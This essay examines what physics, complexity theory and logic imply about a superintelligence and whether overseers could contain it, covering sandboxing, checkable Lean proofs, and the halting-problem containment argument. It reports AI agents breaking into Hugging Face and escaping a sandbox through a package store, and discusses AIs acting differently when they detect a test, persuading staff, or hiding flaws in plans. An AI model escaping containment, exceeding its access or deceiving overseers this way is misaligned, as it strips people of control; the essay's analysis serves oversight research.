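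A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no computer can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, however intelligent the program it runs. Most experts expect them to differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he cut his estimate of the probability that they do from 97% to 95% after AI refuted a related conjecture, then raised it to 96% when AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in November 2026. Fortnow expects that settling P versus NP will need new techniques that AI won't find on its own. But he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs by itself within five years, so this prediction may also be wrong.

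### When a good approximation is hard too

A planner doesn't always need the best solution. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. Tossing a coin for each guest separates about half the pairs on average. A method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the best achievable number. If an AI could guarantee 99%, its inability to find the perfect answer might not matter.

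The Unique Games Conjecture rules this out if P and NP differ. In a unique game, a player must give each item a label, and each rule connects two items so that the label of one determines the label of the other. If some labelling obeys all the rules, the player can easily find it by trying each label on one item and following the rules from there. In 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when the best labelling breaks a few rules. He proposed that, given enough possible labels, it is NP-hard even to distinguish games in which some labelling obeys 99% of the rules from games in which none obeys more than 1%.

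OpenAI released an AI's proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture makes it NP-hard to improve even slightly on a standard approximation method for many optimisation problems. In the two-room example, it is NP-hard to guarantee 88% of the best result. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that OpenAI's results also include direct proofs of NP-hardness for the main applications.

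Moshkovitz described the construction in the proof as "alien craziness", and at first no human understood it. But the proof came with a version that a computer could check line by line. Overseers benefit when proofs are much easier to check than to find. If P equaled NP, finding short proofs would be about as easy as checking them, at least in theory, and overseers would lose some of that benefit.

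### Hard in general, often easy in practice

A problem can be NP-hard even if almost every case that anyone cares about is easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, for example, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. They found a good route, calculated a lower limit on the length of any route, and narrowed the gap between the route's length and that limit to zero, all without trying every route.

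The same is true of satisfiability, the problem of making yes-or-no choices that obey a list of rules. In a work schedule, a rule might be "Anna works on Monday, or Ben works on Tuesday, or Carla has Friday off". With 300 choices there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the atoms in the observable universe. Yet programs routinely solve practical cases with millions of choices, because one decision often settles many others. For random rules that involve three choices each, the hardest cases tend to have a little over four rules per choice. With far fewer rules, most random cases have many solutions and a program finds one easily.

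In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the number of steps needed to solve the worst cases of satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of choices. OpenAI's model refuted it in October 2026 by finding a method whose number of steps grows more slowly. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method still tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 choices and rules, which is more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity predicts that the method will never beat the programs people already use.

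Results about very large inputs can therefore overstate or understate AI's practical ability. Breaking a famous theoretical barrier may give AI no new practical ability, and AI can become very good at solving real cases without breaking one. Fortnow says people are running out of practical problems that would still require P to equal NP. He makes an exception for breaking codes, since code designers can choose hard cases on purpose, whereas nobody is trying to make a timetabling problem difficult.

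Logic sets further limits that more computing power can't remove. No program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list leaves some true statements unprovable. Both results apply equally to people and machines. They rarely prevent anyone from answering a particular question. For example, it's easy to see that a program that only adds two numbers will stop. Whether these results also prevent overseers from containing an AI is a separate dispute.

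### Waiting for experiments

A superintelligence that knew which experiment to run would still have to wait for the result. Suppose thinking takes up a share f of the time a project needs, and an AI does that part s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes half of a project's time and an AI does that thinking a thousand times as fast, the project finishes only about twice as fast. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the project finishes about ten times as fast. Making the AI another thousand times faster would hardly help in either case.

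Even after AI finds a drug, testing and approval can take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026 it treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the kind of large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Genewein and colleagues apply this limit to experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as those on organisms, economies and societies. Better simulations could therefore remove some of the waiting. Engineers already test aircraft wings in software before building them, because they know the equations for air flow and can solve them well enough. Nobody can yet simulate a whole human body this well. Large simulations also take time, though less on faster computers.

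Better planning can also greatly shorten the wait. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 months on average. If mixing the compounds doesn't affect the results, a researcher can find the right one in ten months by testing half of them together, learning which half contains it, and repeating with that half. The researcher could instead number the compounds in binary and test ten mixtures at once, the first containing every compound with a 1 in the first position, the second every compound with a 1 in the second position, and so on. The right compound's number has a 1 in the position of each mixture that works and a 0 in the others, so the researcher can identify it after one month.

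So good planning and parallel work can turn forty years into a month, but they can't produce an answer in a day if the test takes a month. Extra resources also help only up to a point. Suppose a trial has to record 300 heart attacks, and one in ten patients has one each year. With 1,500 patients the trial takes two years, and with 6,000 it takes six months. But a side effect that takes two years to appear won't show up within six months, however many patients are enrolled.

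Some of the delay in medicine comes from rules that protect patients, not from biology. A hostile AI building a weapon could ignore those rules and skip safety tests. But it would still need to know that the weapon worked, and a failed test could alert its overseers. The need for experiments therefore limits an AI more if it gets only one chance than if it can test in private.

### Building things

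Even a perfect designer could not make some logically possible arrangements of matter within a finite space and with finite energy. The everyday limits on building are more important, because factories, power stations and machines take time, materials and energy.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that an AI would need an energy industry full of equipment, just as people do. It adds that people understand the physics of energy so well that they would probably have at least considered whatever a superintelligence built, even if they had never made it work. That is a reasonable guess about energy, but it gives overseers little reassurance. People had considered flying machines for centuries before anyone built a useful one, and having the idea early would not have helped them defend against one.

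Energy also limits large plans. Running 300 million copies of a human-level AI on H100s would take nearly 50 gigawatts, the output of about fifty large nuclear reactors, each of which usually takes years to build. An AI could reduce the power needed by inventing more efficient chips, but somebody would have to manufacture them.

Physics allows faster construction than human industry, though. Some bacteria can double in number every 20 minutes when they have enough food. At that rate, one cell becomes about a trillion in a little over 13 hours. An AI that could design microscopic machines to multiply like this would avoid many of the delays of ordinary factories. But bacteria make more bacteria, using instructions that evolution tested over billions of years. Designing something new that copies itself and also does a useful job would probably take many experiments. The copies also couldn't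 keep doubling for weeks, because they would run out of food or raw materials long before then.

### Whether any of this protects overseers

Genewein and colleagues warn that the limits they describe don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. Landauer's bound gives the minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not the number of bits a brain simulation would have to erase. A simulation that left out most of the detail might be good enough.

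A limit protects overseers only if every way for the AI to get what it wants runs into that limit. A 256-bit key is no protection if the AI can steal it. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't guarantee that a code was safe, because a problem can be hard in some cases but easy in the randomly chosen ones that codes rely on.

A one-time pad is a code that no amount of intelligence or computing power can break. Two people share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. An AI that intercepts a five-letter message can find one key that turns it into START and another that turns it into ABORT, but it has no way to tell which is right. Overseers could use one-time pads to discuss their plans in secret, but they would have to exchange the keys in advance and keep them away from the AI. The pad by itself also wouldn't stop the AI from altering a message on the way.

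Building things in the physical world takes time, which also gives overseers a chance to notice what an AI is doing. This helps least against hacking and persuasion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and remained active there for about two days without anyone having to build anything first. Overseers benefit most when an AI is trying to operate without people, since it would need its own supply of chips, and an advanced chip factory takes years to build. But people are already building chip factories, power stations and data centres for AI as fast as they can, so the AI might only have to wait until they finish.

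## What can be known about a mind more capable than one's own

A superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics and mathematics whatever it decided to do, but people know far less about which decisions it would make. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected a similar story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The difficulty is that an author has to think of every idea a genius character has.

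### Deep Blue's moves and Deep Blue's results

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that when a task is too complicated for anyone to do perfectly, a less capable agent can't predict exactly what a more capable one will do. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played better than its programmers could. They couldn't always have predicted its moves, because then they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves.

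A reader of the article objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get the right move every time. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations.

Overseers can do better by running a second copy of the system and observing what it does. In chess this is easy, because the only input is the position. For a system that interacts with the outside world, overseers would have to reproduce every input it would receive, and the system might behave differently if it detected something artificial.

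Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact chess moves, but they expected it to win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, people become less sure of its next action but more sure of where its actions will lead.

Suppose a person has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose, and so gives each a probability of 5%. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The person's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but they should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. With 20 choices each time, RandomBlue has about a 1 in 10^52 chance of matching Deep Blue's choices for 40 moves in a row. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the person overlooked, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably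 a blunder.

Deep Blue's programmers could predict the result because they knew its goal and that it was strong enough to achieve it from the starting position. Overseers of a superintelligent AI may not know its goal or whether it is capable enough to achieve it from its situation. Even a strong player can lose from a bad enough position. For example, the chess engine Leela usually lost to a grandmaster when it started without its queen.

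Overseers can make some forecasts about an AI even if they don't know its aims. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine whose purpose they can't guess. They could still infer that its makers were very capable, because they could see that its metal pipes would keep their shape and its superconducting cables carried power efficiently. Similarly, overseers can expect an AI to find electricity and computers useful, whatever its aims.

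### Why a chess program won't upset the board

A novice can't predict a chess program's moves but knows that it won't knock over the board when it is losing. The novice can know this without understanding how the program chooses its moves, because the program can only output legal moves, all of which the novice could list.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the strategies it might use. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. People in the eleventh century, for example, wouldn't have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a room.

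The novice's confidence is justified only if the list of options is complete. Arbital imagines a noughts-and-crosses machine that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. No present program could do that, but OpenAI's agents did something comparable when they got onto the internet through a package store, which showed that OpenAI's list of what they could do was wrong.

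Overseers can learn a good deal about what a system won't do without predicting its thoughts, as long as it has few ways to affect the world and somebody has examined them all. This requires examining its hardware and software, which gets harder with every tool the system receives.

An AI can surprise people without being more capable than they are. Arbital points out that it may search among strategies people rarely consider. The program that beat KataGo, for example, was a poor Go player. Vinge's principle doesn't imply that the more capable side can predict the less capable one, so overseers might surprise a superintelligence too.

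### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents Vinge's principle as a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. This would make the person as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false.

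The third step fails if the person has help. Someone could predict the system's decisions without being any cleverer by running a second copy of it, or by learning its plans from it in advance. The proof works for unaided people, but it shows only that they can't predict *every* decision. They could still predict many, such as a chess program's next move when only one is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make better-than-random statistical predictions, and that they can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps.

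He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes a 100% safe AI impossible forever. This doesn't follow, because safety doesn't require predicting every decision. A lock can keep a lift's doors closed between floors even though nobody knows which floor the next passenger will choose. Overseers need to know that certain things won't happen, and they can know that without predicting what will. Perfect safety may be unattainable for other reasons, such as a lock breaking, but those reasons also apply to lifts.

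Yampolskiy also quotes people who thought Vinge had overstated the problem. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and expected competing superintelligences to behave in some ways as economic theory predicts. These forecasts assume a lot about such systems' goals. Michael Nielsen suggested, more cautiously, that people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

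### The halting-problem argument

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to show that computer science rules out containment in principle. If they were right, the strong claim would have a mathematical basis. Their argument uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict what the second will do, and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if predicted to stop, and stop if predicted to run forever, so the prediction would always be wrong.

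Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the containment problem to this one as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T whatsoever. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T stops. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs forever.
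4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is correct. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. Overseers who wanted to be certain would then have to judge every possible program, and no procedure can do that.

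The standard reply is that overseers don't need to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can see what it will do. No general method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that particular operating systems work as specified, and they could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

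Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the problem of finding "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them, and in 2021 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. People could still settle the hard cases individually without a general method, though cases get harder without limit as the machines get bigger.

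Overseers can also tolerate false alarms, whereas the theorem requires Harm to be right every time. A cautious checker could approve only programs it can prove harmless and reject all the others. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. The published version of the argument, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), is more careful than the first. It describes "total containment" as impossible but concedes that approximate methods could have an arbitrarily small error rate. Under the theorem, all of those errors could be false alarms.

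Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of programs, and that a system restricted in this way couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a serious practical objection. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers that nobody designed individually, and nobody has written an exact definition of "harm". Those difficulties don't depend on Turing's theorem. CSER grants that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

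Overseers might find it easier to prove things about the container than about the AI. Suppose a short program sits between the AI and its overseers and passes on only "yes" or "no". People could prove that it does so whatever the AI sends. Twenty answers could then carry at most 2^20, or about a million, different messages, however intelligent the AI was. The proof wouldn't rule out a hardware fault, or prevent an overseer from connecting the AI to the internet because it had answered that this was safe.

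#### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Fox (2024) answers in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem covers only which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not how it produces them. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same answers at once. If speed is part of intelligence, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a general test for intelligence could exist.

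Fox makes a similar point about containment. A machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Its output would be identical to that of a machine that never touched the secret, but anyone watching its memory could have read the secret. Fox doesn't claim that general tests for intelligence or containment exist, and he suspects there is none for containment. His objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof, because that proof doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. The simpler reply, that overseers have to examine the systems people actually build and not every possible one, matters more to them.

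### A proof of 17 million lines

When an answer is easier to check than to find, people can be sure that a more capable mind is right even if they can't follow its thinking. The best example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026.

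*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof took up more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who checked ten pages a day would need nearly 70 years. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It came to 17 million lines, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes as probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written.

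Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. They had confirmed four things:

- The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own computers.
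- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid, according to several checking programs by different people in different programming languages.

These checks don't require trusting Claude. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. The kernel can have faults, and Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models helped people find a number of them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a fault instead of writing a real proof. Breitner therefore made a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Before running the checkers, the Lean community also converted the proof into plain data so that malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere.

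The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks using Claude Code, an AI agent from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. The agent only operated the checking programs; it would have been worrying if he had asked for its opinion instead. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work. Five days later, people at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted after a five-hour run.

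People knew that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was correct before they understood it. As of 22 November, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

People still have to understand the question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean mathematics blog, shows how easily this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem in that code. OpenAI hadn't claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only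 "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

### Why most plans have no such check

A few plans are as easy to check as a proof. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. If the opponent has three replies each time, the justification covers 3^11, or 177,147, lines of play. A person would struggle to read them all, but an ordinary computer could check them almost at once.

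This works because the rules of chess are complete and "checkmate" has an exact meaning. If an AI proposed a plan to end an epidemic, somebody would have to define success precisely enough for a computer to test, including everything the plan must not do. The false version of Fermat's theorem was only one line long, and a definition of "without doing anything we would regret" would be far longer. A proof would also need premises about how the virus, the hospitals and the public will behave. If one of those premises is wrong, the plan can fail even though the reasoning is valid.

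Overseers can check parts of a more capable AI's plan, for example by testing a proposed drug on cells or recalculating the cost, but they usually can't check in advance whether the parts will work together as promised. An AI that wanted approval for a harmful plan could look for one whose flaws they were likely to miss. It could not do that with a Lean proof, because the kernel that checks the proof applies the same rules however persuasive the author is.

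Yampolskiy goes further and argues that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and understandable. His example is a system that decides on a mortgage by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that affected the decision, while one that lists all hundred with their weights is hard to learn much from. He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Similarly, some decisions may have no accurate description shorter than the system itself.

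But overseers often don't need the whole explanation. To find out whether the mortgage system uses an applicant's religion, they can change that one entry and see whether the decision changes. The test is incomplete, since the applicant's address might also reveal their religion, but overseers can run it without understanding the other 99 facts.

A superintelligence also couldn't prove in advance that its plan for escaping its overseers would work, because the plan would depend on assumptions about people and machines that might be wrong.

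### "It would think of something"

A common response to a proposed safeguard is that a superintelligence would think of a way around it. This apparent prediction fits any outcome, because its proponents can say that a system that escapes has found a way around the safeguard and that one that doesn't is waiting for a better moment. No outcome can be evidence for the claim if none would be evidence against it.

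The same reasoning would also show that a superintelligence could win at noughts and crosses against someone who knows how to force a draw, or guess a password chosen by throwing dice. People who reason this way usually mean only that the overseers' list of possible attacks is probably incomplete.

The claim would be better if the people making it said in advance what would prove it wrong. For example, they could predict that agents at least as capable as OpenAI's will escape a similar sandbox within a week in most trials.

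### "I cannot see how, so it could not"

The opposite mistake is to treat the limits of one's own imagination as limits on the machine. Fox recalls that prominent computer scientists said no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go, among other things. Machines have done both. Fox concludes that such predictions are naive or unimaginative, with two exceptions. He is confident that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, couldn't compute given unlimited time.

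Fox's examples show that experts can be wrong when their only reason for a prediction is that they can't think of a method. They don't show how often such predictions fail, because failed predictions are easier to remember than successful ones.

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* similarly argues that if other people can do things that look impossible, a superintelligence will do things that surprise us even more. Trevor Rainbolt, for example, identified Indonesia from a photograph of nothing but blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of floors and windows, according to the essay. Magnus Carlsen played ten opponents at chess while blindfolded. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the telephone, and Joaquín "El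 Chapo" Guzmán ran his drug empire from prison.

These examples do not show that intelligence was the main cause, and readers raised good objections to them. The video of Rainbolt shows his best guesses, and he credits his skill largely to practice. Strong chess players often find blindfold chess easier than they expected. Robbers surrounded by police have good reasons to surrender regardless of who negotiates with them by telephone. El Chapo's brother ran the business while associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe prison staff.

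These objections seriously weaken the essay as evidence about what intelligence can do, but they hardly affect its point about spectators. Someone who had judged it impossible to run a drug empire from a cell would have been wrong because they hadn't thought of the brother and the cash. Still, without money or allies outside, El Chapo would have been in a much weaker position, and an AI in a sealed computer might be too. One reader responded with the example of the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards with propaganda and made contact with a group outside. But Nechayev still needed guards who would talk to him, and he never escaped.

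### What a disciplined claim must state

Claims about what a superintelligence could or couldn't do are easier to judge when they specify its resources, time and information, and the physical limits that apply. For example, whether the chess engine Leela can beat a grandmaster depends on which piece it starts without and how long the grandmaster has to think.

The table applies this to two claims, one that a system could do something and one that it couldn't.

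| What to state | "It could talk an employee into revealing a password" | "It could not find our encryption key by trying them all" |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Text chat with one employee, no money to offer | One gigawatt of electricity |
| Time | An hour a day for a month | One year |
| Information | The employee's public posts, but not the company's security rules | The encrypted message, but nothing about the random 128-bit key |
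| Physical limit | None that rules it out | The minimum energy for erasing a bit at room temperature |

The claim about the key can now be checked with a calculation. A computer drawing a gigawatt for a year uses about 3 × 10^16 joules. If it erases one bit for each key it tries, trying every 128-bit key takes at least 10^18 joules, so it could try at most about 3% of them. A critic can challenge the assumption about erasing bits, for example by pointing to reversible computers. The calculation covers only brute force, so anyone who wants to conclude that the message is safe has to address cleverer methods and theft separately.

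No physical law settles the claim about the password, so it should be stated as a success rate and tested by experiment. Researchers could give current systems a month to persuade volunteers to reveal a password, with each volunteer losing real money if they do, and count how many reveal it. This wouldn't measure a superintelligence directly, but if the rate rose steadily from one generation of models to the next, that would be a reason to expect a higher rate from a more capable system. If the rate stayed level, that would be some evidence of a ceiling.

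Physical limits are the most likely to hold for minds that nobody can yet test. Yampolskiy quotes the example that people know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. He also quotes a weaker argument against faster-than-light travel, which is that if any intelligence could learn to do it, the absence of visitors from other stars would be harder to explain. People understand human psychology much less well than chemistry, so they should be far less confident about what a superintelligence could not persuade somebody to do.
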